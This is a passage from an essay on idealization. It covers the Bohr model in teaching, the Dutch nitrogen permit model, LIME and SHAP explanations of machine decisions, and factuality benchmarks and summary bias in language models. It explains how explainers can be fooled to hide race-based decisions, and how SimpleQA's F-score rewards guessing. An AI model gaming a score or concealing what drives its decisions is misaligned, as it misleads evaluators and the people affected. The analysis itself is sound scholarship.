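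McKagan and colleagues ran their own study at the University of Colorado, in a modern physics course for engineering students that covered the Bohr model and later ones. In four successive semesters, the final exam asked students to describe a hydrogen atom in its lowest state and to draw a picture of how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus. The question did not mention models, so that students would use whichever came naturally. The researchers recorded whether each answer used Bohr's orbits, the quantum cloud or an intermediate model in which the electron is a wave on a ring. Two people independently coded 50 answers from each semester and, after refining their criteria, agreed on 93 per cent.

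| Semester | Answers | Used the quantum cloud | Used only Bohr's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2005 | 179 | 72% | 23% |
| Spring 2006 | 175 | 60% | 29% |
| Autumn 2006 and spring 2007 | 237 | 76–80% | 13–16% |

The drop from 72 to 60 per cent probably came from the exam. In the first semester a follow-up question required the quantum model, which may have reminded students to use it. The teachers had been leaving five weeks between the early models and the quantum atom, and many students seemed to see no connection. For the last two semesters, the teachers compared the quantum model directly with its predecessors and discussed why it was better.

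McKagan and colleagues conclude that the Bohr model is not an obstacle to learning the quantum model, but their results support only the weaker claim that most students can get past it in a well-designed course. They could not persuade any colleague to leave the Bohr model out, so they had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the 13 to 16 per cent would have been smaller without it. The instructor also changed when the course did, although scores on 23 shared multiple-choice questions stayed about the same.

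Two other studies that they cite found similar results. After a German secondary school course and a Greek course for teachers, both of which contrasted Bohr's model with quantum mechanics, 77 and 99 per cent of participants respectively drew a quantum atom. All three courses compared the models explicitly, which may matter more than whether the false one is taught. Leaving it out would not keep it from students, since most of them already picture electrons in orbits when they arrive at university.

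### When there is no next lesson

About a quarter of the first two groups of Colorado students still described only Bohr's atom at the end of a course that went beyond its orbits. Most people never take such a course. According to Scientific American's *Why It's Okay to Teach Wrong Ideas in Physics*, Bohr's atom is still the one people recognize most.

If a student never learns more than the Bohr model, the orbits can't be justified as preparation for a better view. Elgin's defence can still rest on the true beliefs that come with the false one. An adult who remembers only the orbits knows that atoms have a nucleus with electrons around it. If the lesson included the spectrum, they may also know that each element gives off its own colours.

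A teacher could convey these truths without an orbit by saying that electrons form a cloud around the nucleus and that only certain energies are possible. This is as short as the planetary story and closer to the truth. It would serve a pupil who will never calculate anything about atoms at least as well, and that pupil may be the most at risk of the overconfidence that a simplified account can cause.

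The orbits are more useful than the cloud to a pupil who will do the calculation. A pupil can use school algebra to calculate hydrogen's lowest energy, −13.6 eV, from a circular orbit, and then the wavelength of its red line, whereas the cloud requires mathematics that few pupils know. McKagan and colleagues add that physicists still use Bohr's model for simple problems, and that students can learn from it how scientists build a model and why they give one up. That lesson depends on pupils hearing that the model failed. Even in the Colorado course, most students could describe each model but had trouble explaining why it had replaced the one before.

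When only some pupils in a class will go on to study more physics, a teacher can draw the orbits and explain that they give the right energies for hydrogen but the wrong ones for helium, and that electrons don't really follow these paths. Pupils who never study physics again will then at least have heard which part of the picture is false.

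## The Dutch nitrogen model and explanations of machine decisions

When a government or a company simplifies, the error can harm people who had no say in it, whereas Bohr's orbits do little harm to a pupil who never uses them in a calculation. Sullivan compares two idealizations, the ideal gas law and a Dutch calculation of nitrogen pollution that treated roads differently from farms. Scientists still use the gas law, but the Dutch government had to change its calculation. Sullivan then asks whether the usual explanations of machine decisions are more like the gas law or the Dutch calculation.

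### Roads and barns

Dutch farms release nitrogen mostly as ammonia, and traffic releases it mostly as nitrogen oxides. Wind carries both to nature reserves, where too much nitrogen damages the habitats. Under European law, anyone who wants to build a road or enlarge a farm has to assess whether the extra nitrogen could harm a protected reserve. In the Netherlands they do this with an official program called AERIUS Calculator.

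For years the program ignored nitrogen from traffic once it was more than 5 km from the road. It counted nitrogen from barns and factories anywhere in the country until the amount fell below 0.005 moles (about 0.07 grams) per hectare a year. If a reserve lay 10 km from both a barn and a motorway, the program gave a figure for the barn but none for the motorway.

The Raad van State (2023), the country's highest administrative court, traced this difference to the program's use of two models. SRM2 handled the roads. Its developers had designed it to estimate air quality close to traffic, where its 5 km limit hardly matters. Everything else was handled by OPS, which came from work on pollution over the whole country and had no distance limit.

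According to Sullivan, modellers at RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, used the 5 km limit to reduce computation and later removed it because it put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan dates the model to 2021, but official documents show that the government had already used the limit in its 2019 calculations for a motorway. They also show that the limit applied only to individual projects. To estimate the total nitrogen falling on the Netherlands, RIVM used OPS for roads as well, with no limit. The limit therefore led to unequal treatment in the permits, but it did not make the national figures understate the roads' share.

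### From 5 km to 25 km

In 2019 a court ruling halted many permits for farms and building projects, and farmers' organisations questioned the calculations behind the nitrogen rules. The government appointed an expert committee, the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, which reported in *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020) ("Measure more, calculate more robustly"). The committee found the Dutch system good enough for national calculations but the program AERIUS Calculator unfit for deciding permits, because it gave far more detail than the science could support and treated sectors unequally. It used different models for different sectors and applied a 5 km limit to roads but not to barns.

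Environmentalists challenged the 5 km limit in court when they opposed a plan to extend one motorway and widen another near Arnhem. One group argued that about 80 per cent of the nitrogen from traffic lands beyond that distance. The minister replied that nobody could meaningfully trace such distant nitrogen to a single project, and that SRM2 suited roads better because it took account of features such as noise barriers. In January 2021 the Raad van State (2021) found this justification inadequate. The court did not find it clear what "meaningfully" meant, or why the program could trace nitrogen from other sources much further.

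The government then adopted a single limit of 25 km for every kind of source, and added it to the program in January 2022. When the environmentalists challenged this limit too, the Raad van State upheld it in April 2023. The minister had given three technical reasons:

- The basic method assumes steady weather, which in the Netherlands lasts about an hour. In that time the air travels 10 to 25 km.
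- Researchers had compared calculations for single sources with measurements only up to about 20 km away.
- Beyond 25 km, the result for a single source was probably uncertain by more than a factor of two, so a calculated 1 gram might really be less than half a gram or more than two.

The court's own technical advisers thought these reasons could support a limit of 25 km but did not make it scientifically necessary. They thought the same studies could also have supported a different limit or no limit, but the court preferred the view of the minister's experts.

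The new rule was therefore only partly a de-idealization. For roads, the program now covered five times the distance. For barns and factories it covered less, because it had previously followed their nitrogen across the country. On average, about half of the nitrogen that a Dutch source drops on the Netherlands lands more than 25 km away. Permit calculations now leave out that half. It still appears in the national total, and the government has to deal with it through general measures to protect nature.

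In *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA)* (2022), a set of answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the nature minister wrote that the 25 km limit had ended the unequal treatment and denied that any sector had been disadvantaged. Opponents of the motorway disagreed. Ammonia lands closer to its source than nitrogen oxides do, so the limit leaves out less of a farm's nitrogen than of a road's. Tall factory chimneys benefit from the limit more than either. The Raad van State accepted that sources differ, but held that this did not affect how reliable the model was.

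Even with equal distances, the two models gave different results. Within 5 km of a road the program still used SRM2, and RIVM acknowledged that OPS gave results 1.8 times as high on average. Part of the problem was that OPS overestimated the amount of nitrogen dioxide near roads, where exhaust gas has had little time to react with ozone. Nitrogen dioxide settles faster than nitric oxide. RIVM had compensated by leaving nitric oxide out of the road calculation, so that the two errors roughly cancelled out.

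This also mattered to farmers, because the government planned to offset some of the motorway's nitrogen by cutting emissions from farms. Objectors complained that the government was comparing a low estimate for the road with a full one for the farms. The court rejected the complaint because SRM2 reflected the best knowledge available when the government made the decision. But a revised version of the program released in January 2023 often gave higher figures within 5 km of a road, which suggests that the objectors were at least partly right.

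### A small error that falls on one party

The committee's verdict is an example of adequacy for purpose, since the same models can be good enough for a national total and not for a single permit. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose that a hundred equal sources each have a typical error of 50 per cent, and that the errors are independent. The typical error in the total is then only

50% ÷ √100 = 5%.

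The figures are too high for some sources and too low for others. Most of these errors cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help a farmer whose own figure is 50 per cent too high.

The 5 km limit caused a different kind of error, because it always favoured road builders. Suppose barns in a region deposit 950 kg of nitrogen a year on nature reserves and roads deposit 50 kg, of which 30 kg lands more than 5 km from the road. The limit leaves out those 30 kg, so the calculated total is 970 kg instead of 1,000, an error of 3 per cent. An official who accepted errors of up to 5 per cent would approve the calculation, even though its figure for roads is 60 per cent too low. If everyone had to offset their calculated share, road builders would offset 20 kg instead of 50, while farmers would offset all 950.

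Applying the 5 km limit to barns as well would have treated roads and barns more equally but made the calculation less accurate. A single measure of accuracy therefore can't show whether a simplification is fair. Strevens's rule that an explanation may distort only factors that make no difference can't show this either. The rule would exclude the 5 km limit for a road whose nitrogen could harm a distant reserve, but it applies to one explanation at a time and gives no way to compare the errors that different people bear.

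### A simple formula for a complex model

Banks and hospitals use machine-learning models that are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to decision. People call these models black boxes. LIME (Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) and SHAP (Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, 2017) are widely used to explain individual decisions. Both estimate how much each feature of a case, such as an applicant's debt, contributed to the result.

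A small invented example shows how they work. Suppose that a bank's model calculates

risk = debt in thousands of euros × number of missed payments

and refuses anyone whose risk is above 25. (Real models are far more complicated, and a bank with a formula this simple could just publish it.) An applicant who owes €20,000 and has missed three payments has a risk of 60, so the bank refuses the loan.

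LIME starts by making up cases similar to the applicant's and running the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the real one. With debts of 18, 20 and 22 thousand euros, and two, three and four missed payments, the best linear formula is

risk ≈ 60 + 3 × (debt − 20) + 20 × (missed payments − 3).

| Debt | Missed payments | Risk by the bank's model | Risk by LIME's formula |
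|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| €22,000 | 4 | 88 | 86 |
| €18,000 | 2 | 36 | 34 |
| €10,000 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| €40,000 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In all nine made-up cases, the formula is within 2 points of the model. Further from these cases, it fails badly. For a person who owes €40,000 but has never missed a payment, the bank's model gives a risk of 0, while LIME's formula gives 60. Like v = gt, the formula is accurate only within a certain range, and nobody can find the limits of that range from the formula alone.

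SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the members of the team. SHAP starts from a comparison case, which in this example is an applicant with no debt and no missed payments, whose risk is zero. It then puts in the real features one at a time and records how much the risk rises. Adding the debt first changes nothing, because 20 × 0 is still 0, and adding the missed payments then raises the risk by 60. In the other order, the missed payments add nothing and the debt adds 60. SHAP averages the two orders:

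contribution of the debt = (0 + 60) ÷ 2 = 30

contribution of the missed payments = (60 + 0) ÷ 2 = 30.

The contributions add up to the correct total, but they could mislead the applicant. Paying off the debt would reduce the risk to zero, but someone who reads that debt contributed 30 points may expect a risk of 30 to remain, which is still too high for a loan. LIME's formula correctly gives zero, but it also implies a risk of −60 for someone with neither debt nor missed payments. Both methods' arithmetic is correct, but SHAP divides up the whole result while LIME estimates the effect of small changes, and an applicant who sees only a list of numbers can't tell which of these was calculated.

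### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's defence

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to black-box models in high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons, which Sullivan quotes, is that explanations of such models "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly.

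The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods like LIME produce idealized models of the black box. These models simplify it, identify the factors that make a difference, and focus on the pattern of cause and effect behind one decision. Their falsehoods could then be harmless or even useful, as in the standard explanation of Boyle's law, which assumes that gas molecules never collide.

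The comparison with the ideal gas law is a good answer to the charge that the explanations are false, because PV = nRT is also false under some conditions. But it doesn't answer the rest of Rudin's case. If a model that people can follow makes equally good decisions, a bank has no reason to use a black box and explain it approximately. Sullivan adds that Fleisher describes what these methods aim to do without showing that they succeed. Physicists can use measurements and the van der Waals equation to tell roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but the applicant has no similar way to tell when LIME's explanation fails.

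### Sullivan's five features

Sullivan's framework for making this check is called SIDEs, short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations". It divides any simplified explanation of a machine decision into five features:

| Feature | What it covers | The loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Helping the applicant understand the refusal |
| Idealization practice | The way of simplifying, and its justification | Distorting minor influences to bring out the main ones |
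| Ideals | The values behind that practice | Simplicity, and finding the difference-makers |
| Rules | Tests of whether the explanation meets those ideals | Leaving out the minor influences must not reverse the decision |
| User-facing explanation | What the person actually receives | "Your debt and your missed payments each added 30 points" |

An explanation can fail at any of these points, or because the points do not fit together. LIME, for example, was designed to help users decide when to trust a model. Sullivan points out that trust can mean different things. A patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only once they know the reasons. An explanation can also lead users to trust a model when they shouldn't. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found in 2020 that misleading explanations could manipulate users' trust in a black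 box.

The last feature has no counterpart in most philosophy of science, where the users of an idealization are usually scientists. The ideal gas law works well partly because its users know enough physics to recognise what is false in it. But someone whose loan application has failed may know nothing about machine learning. Sullivan therefore counts an explanation as a failure if it misleads its readers, even when it is mathematically sound. One danger is "explanation hacking", where a flexible method can produce many explanations and a company picks the one its customers will find most agreeable.

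### Testing for difference-makers

To show how the rules might work, Sullivan assumes that LIME and SHAP are minimalist idealizations in Strevens's sense, so that they may distort only what makes no difference to the decision. She suggests three ways to test this.

The first rule requires the explanation to give the same result as the black box for every possible input:

b(x) = e(x) for all x,

where b is the black box, e is the explanation and x is a case. LIME's formula for the loan fails because of the person with €40,000 of debt. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for science, since the ideal gas law would fail it as well. Exact agreement is a more reasonable demand for yes-or-no decisions, because nobody can be nearly refused a loan.

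Real methods have fallen well short of it. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method approached 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. At 85 per cent, an explanation would give the wrong result for 150 of every 1,000 applicants. As with the nitrogen, the errors may be spread unevenly. The explanation could be right about all of 750 applicants from one group and only 100 of 250 from another, and the overall figure would still be 85 per cent.

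Even perfect agreement would not show that an explanation gives the right reasons. If everyone in the bank's records with a large debt had also missed payments, an explanation based only on debt could match every decision of a model that used only missed payments.

Sullivan's second rule deals with this by testing the features themselves. One takes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removes them from the input, and checks that the decision stays the same:

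b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of supposedly irrelevant features,

where X is the full set of features. In the loan example, an explanation that left out debt would fail, because without the debt the risk falls from 60 to 0. One that left out the applicant's age would pass, because the model doesn't use it.

The rule covers every set of irrelevant features because features that look irrelevant individually can matter together. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a fraud conviction, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so each looks irrelevant, but removing both reverses it. Testing every combination soon becomes laborious, since there are 1,023 for ten supposedly irrelevant features. Someone also has to decide what "removing" a feature means, because most models need a value for every input, and a debt of zero is not the same as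 an unknown debt.

The third rule requires only that either of the other two hold with more than a certain probability. An engineer looking for faults in a model might find this good enough, but an applicant usually wants to know the actual reason for a refusal, not the most probable one. Sullivan thinks even 80 per cent may be too low to show that an explanation has found the causes of a decision.

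Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the second rule directly. The best evidence came from attempts to deceive the methods. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues hid from both LIME and SHAP the feature that mattered most to a decision. This is possible because both methods run the model on made-up cases, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest bank could build a model that judges real applicants by their race and made-up ones by their debt, and the explanation would then point to debt. In 2019 a group led by Amirata Ghorbani had found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanation.

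Sullivan concludes that idealization failure is common among the leading methods. The evidence of failure is stronger for the first rule than for the second. The agreement figures show directly that the explanations do not match the black box, while the attacks show that somebody can make LIME and SHAP hide a difference-maker, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The experiments date from 2019 and 2020, so they can't show how well newer methods perform. The conclusion also depends on treating the methods as minimalist idealizations, which Sullivan adopts only as a working hypothesis.

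One alternative is to treat LIME, SHAP and other methods as partial models of the same black box, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This would make deception harder, since Slack's attacks on LIME did not work against SHAP, although those on SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody would have to decide what to do when the methods disagree, as they do about the applicant's debt. Several explanations at once can also confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may suit engineers who are checking a model better than it suits the public.

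Another possibility is that these methods idealize in a new way. Scientists usually ignore the details of particular cases to find a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. Sullivan suggests that philosophers could study this as a separate practice, but warns that naming it would not justify it.

### Explanations that give advice

Some methods produce counterfactual explanations. Instead of using a separate formula, they search for small changes to the input that would reverse the black box's decision. In the loan example, the applicant could learn that "with a debt of €8,000, you would have got the loan", since 8 × 3 = 24. "With only one missed payment, you would have got the loan" is equally correct. Defenders of these methods say that such statements cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself.

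Somebody still has to choose which factors to mention, and the choice can hide important ones. A loan applicant can pay off a debt but can't undo a missed payment, so a bank that wants to be helpful will mention the debt. Now suppose that the applicant's sex had affected the decision most. Helpful advice would leave this out too, because the applicant can't act on it, and the applicant would never learn of the discrimination even though everything in the advice was true. Sullivan accepts such omissions if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not the reasons for its decision. That would prevent a misunderstanding but would not reveal the discrimination, so an applicant who might want to contest the decision would also need the reasons.

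Good advice also has to account for facts outside the model. The bank's formula treats debt and missed payments as separate, but an applicant who uses all their savings to pay off a loan may then miss the next payment on something else. To give reliable advice, a method would need to represent how debt, savings and missed payments affect one another in the applicant's life. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most work on such advice does not attempt this.

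### From the model to the world

Scientists also use LIME and SHAP to learn about nature. They train a model to predict, say, which patients will develop a disease, and then examine which features the model relies on. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) list recent examples from neuroscience, physics, economics and medicine. They argue that this procedure cannot show how the world works, no matter how good the model and the explanation are.

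They distinguish two tests. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither test shows whether the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcome. Suppose a gene that causes a disease always occurs together with a second, harmless gene. A model that uses only the harmless gene will predict the disease as well as one that uses the real cause. A faithful explanation will identify the harmless gene as the basis for the model's predictions. A researcher who concluded that this gene causes the disease would be wrong, even though the predictions and the explanation were both correct.

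Oh and Jin therefore distinguish a strong and a weak reading of such explanations. On the strong reading, which they reject unless independent evidence supports it, the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the weak reading, the explanation only suggests how the phenomenon might work, giving researchers a hypothesis to investigate. Even the weak reading needs some outside support, from an established theory, a better-understood system or the possibility of an experiment. Without it, nobody can tell a promising feature from an accident of the training data. In the example, researchers could look for people who carry only one of the two genes, or alter each gene separately in cells.

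More detailed explanations do not remove the difficulty. Some researchers try to trace the circuits inside a neural network that produce a result, which reveals much more than a list of important features does. But Oh and Jin point out that this is still information about the network.

Their argument is about science, and it applies only in part to decisions about people. A faithful explanation of the model is enough for a refused applicant who asks "Why did the bank's model refuse me?", but not for one who asks "Am I likely to default?", which is a question about the world. The bank's records may show that people with missed payments default more often, and its model may predict this well, but that does not establish that the missed payments cause the defaults. Both might result from an illness or a lost job. "Your missed payments make you a risk" could therefore be faithful to the model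 and still give the applicant a false idea of their own situation. "The model gave you a high risk because of your missed payments" is about as short and stays within what the explanation can support.

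## Short answers from language models: rules, grading and measured errors

LIME and SHAP explain a decision with a few numbers, while language models such as ChatGPT and Claude explain almost any subject in ordinary sentences, to people about whom they may have very little information. The companies that build these language models already use standards for inexact answers, the most precise of which concern rounded numbers.

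### When is a rounded number correct?

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of how often language models get facts right (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It has 4,326 short questions, each with one reference answer that two people reached independently. Another language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

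A number has to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The grader's instructions use the example of the number of citations to the "Transformer paper", which introduced the design behind most language models. The reference answer is 120k, a figure to the nearest 10,000, so any answer that rounds to 120,000 passes.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter, corrected version of the test, produced at Google. It drops the rule about significant figures and includes an acceptable range in each numerical reference answer. For the Transformer paper, the range is 118k to 122k.

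| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 120k | correct | correct |
| 124k | correct | incorrect |
| 115k | correct | incorrect |
| 113k | incorrect | incorrect |
| around 100k | not attempted | not attempted |
| more than 50k | not attempted | not attempted |

OpenAI's rule resembles Hoek's account of loose talk, on which "six foot one" means six foot one to the nearest inch. But on Hoek's account the precision depends on the speaker's words and the question, while under OpenAI's rule it depends on the reference answer, which the model being tested never sees. With a reference answer of 120k, the response "115k" passes despite an error of 4 per cent. If the reference answer had been 120,314, the response "120k" would have failed with an error of 0.3 per cent.

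A reference answer doesn't always show how many of its figures are significant. Haas and colleagues had the grader mark the same responses ten times and looked for cases where its marks varied. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered that she classified three a minute, or 180 an hour. That is right if 200 is rounded to the nearest hundred and wrong if it is exact. One example in OpenAI's instructions breaks their own rule by accepting 1.75 m for a man whose height is 1.73 m, while Google's version allows 1.72 to 1.74 m.

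Google's ranges depend mainly on the size of the number. Counts up to 50 usually have to be exact, numbers from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1 per cent, and larger ones by about 5 per cent, though the range for the Transformer paper is narrower than this scheme suggests. This is a test of approximate truth with a fixed margin that depends little on what the asker wants to know. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. A response that was off by 100,000 would pass, although on Lasersohn's account the word "exact" should remove most of the slack. The old rule failed a response that was off by 46.

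Both approaches are still in use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another test from Google, gives the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene as 206 °C and accepts any answer from 203 to 206 °C. *Cortex* (2026) keeps the original test's three grades.

### When guessing pays

The grade "not attempted" deals with answers that say too little. "More than 50k" is true, but like "zero or more planets" it earns no credit. SimpleQA combines the three grades into one number, the F-score:

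F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n),

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. Wei and colleagues warn that under this formula a model should always guess when it is at least 50 per cent sure. Guessing usually pays well below that. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction whether the answer is right or wrong, and a right answer adds 2 to the top. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.38, so it would have gained from any guess with a chance above 19 per cent.

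Wei and colleagues also describe a scoring method without this loophole, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. A similar penalty would stop a weather forecaster from announcing wind on a 51 per cent chance.

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. GPT-4o answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly and 61 per cent incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29 per cent correctly and 36 per cent incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38 to 35. If the score had been the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude would have ranked higher, with −7 against GPT-4o's −23.

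### Why these tests cannot grade an explanation

Wei and colleagues included only questions with a single, indisputable answer. They leave open whether a model that does well on these questions also writes accurate long answers. Google instructs the grader to ignore any part of a response that doesn't answer the question, unless it contradicts the reference answer.

If a question asked for the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, the answer "656 nanometres, because the electron drops to an orbit closer to the nucleus" would count as correct, although the orbits do not exist. The test could not include "Why does hydrogen glow red?", because that question has many acceptable answers at different levels of detail. Elgin, Strevens and Khalifa disagree about this kind of answer, and a margin of error cannot settle their dispute.

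### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard for everything an AI system says. They write that the system would ideally be clear and informative and never use true statements to mislead. They consider this too vague to enforce, so they propose a narrower rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The rule applies regardless of the system's reasons for making the statement or a particular listener's reaction to it.

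The narrow rule against falsehoods almost never requires a system to volunteer information. In the loan example from the previous section, a bank would not break this rule if it truthfully advised an applicant to pay off a debt but didn't mention that the applicant's sex had affected the decision most.

For inexact statements, Evans and colleagues suggest a score from 0 to 1. If a claim is clear, the score is the probability that it is true. If it is vague, like "It will happen around 2pm", the score is a looser measure of accuracy. An ambiguous claim gets an average, weighted by how likely listeners are to interpret it each way. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of its height but not of its volume. If nine listeners in ten think of height, the score is

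0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Simply averaging the scores of many claims would let a large number of slight inaccuracies outweigh one serious falsehood. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how bad a claim is by

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger a gives more weight to serious falsehoods. If a is 1, ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 are as bad as one complete falsehood. If a is 3, it takes a thousand of them. The formula needs a measure of closeness to the truth, which Evans and colleagues leave open, so the difficulties with planets and weather reports would come back here.

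Evans and colleagues write that simplified explanations for children are often strictly false but still beneficial, and that the benefit doesn't depend on the child taking them as literally true. An AI system could therefore say that it is simplifying, much as a storyteller announces a story. This is close to Elgin's distinction between believing a falsehood and accepting it for a limited purpose. But a pupil would not learn from a general warning which part of Bohr's model of the atom is false. Evans and colleagues also worry that caveats could become so common that people would ignore them, as they ignore companies' terms of service.

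A user's best protection against misleading omissions is to ask a follow-up question, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind about the answer, or whether a knowledgeable third party would call it misleading. The museum visitor who hears that a balloon swells 85 times could ask either question without knowing that temperature matters. This only works if the visitor thinks to ask and the system answers truthfully.

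### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's rules for Claude rely more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when errors would do so much harm that behaviour has to be predictable. They want Claude to speak frankly and treat people as intelligent adults, and they reject "hedge-everything" answers. Claude may choose what to emphasize, but the constitution forbids it from creating false impressions on purpose through selective framing or technically true statements.

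The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also lists selective emphasis as one way a model could push its own agenda.

In the loan example, both companies' rules are stricter than the rule against negligent falsehoods, because a system that deliberately hid the effect of the applicant's sex would break them. They are less helpful with the Bohr atom, because a tutor who describes an electron circling the nucleus is not trying to deceive anyone, and a ban on deliberate deception does not set a limit on how inaccurate a well-meant simplification may be.

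Fitting answers to their audience could make lies harder to catch. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that talks to each person separately could lie to those who know least and tell experts the truth, so nobody able to notice the falsehood would hear it. Honest teachers also tell beginners things they would not tell a colleague. One way to distinguish such simplifications from lies would be to show the beginner's answer to an expert and ask whether it is fair.

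### Summaries that claim too much

Summarizing research is a good test of simplification, because one can compare the short version with the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, did this for 4,900 summaries by ten models. The originals were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

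- It makes a claim about a whole category, such as "patients", where the original described the people studied or gave a quantity.
- It uses the present tense where the original used the past.
- It recommends something where the original only described a result.

One original text reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. It left out the doses and the 26 weeks, which are part of the finding's range of validity. A doctor who reads only the summary can't work them out, just as v = gt alone doesn't show how long the formula stays accurate.

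Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds. The models' summaries usually contained more:

| Model | Summaries with broad conclusions, simple request | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

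Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Across the study, summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Turning off most of the randomness in a model's output reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

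Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts who had summarized the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. This may be because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which teaches models to leave out qualifications.

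The percentages measure departures from the original text, many of which may be harmless. One model changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, and few readers would interpret the two versions differently. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader claims, and they accept that some broad claims are justified. The study therefore shows that six of the ten models tended to broaden the conclusions of abstracts, and that the three models compared with experts did so more than the experts, but it does not establish how often any model misled anyone.

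Their newest models date from early 2025, so the figures can't be applied to the models of late 2026. More recent research gives only indirect evidence. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including claims about whole categories, higher than laypeople or experts did, which might explain why models make so many claims of that kind. *SciZoom* (2026), which tests summaries of the same paper at different lengths, found contradictions between versions in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. This suggests that outright errors are rare, but a test for contradictions would miss most overgeneralization, because "the drug works" does not contradict "the drug worked for 26 weeks".

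Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether a reader can recover what is missing. They want AI tools for scientific literature to report both. For the diabetes drug, a tool might report that it left out the doses and the trial's length, and link to the sentence that gives them.

### Easy texts and confident readers

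A simplified answer can also change how much people trust their own judgement. In an experiment published in 2017, before language models were common, the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues found that laypeople agreed more with the claims in science articles, and were more confident in judging them, when the articles were written for the public rather than for experts. Greater confidence is not a mistake when an article is right, so the danger depends on how well readers can tell when one is wrong.

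Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, either in words or as a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
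|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

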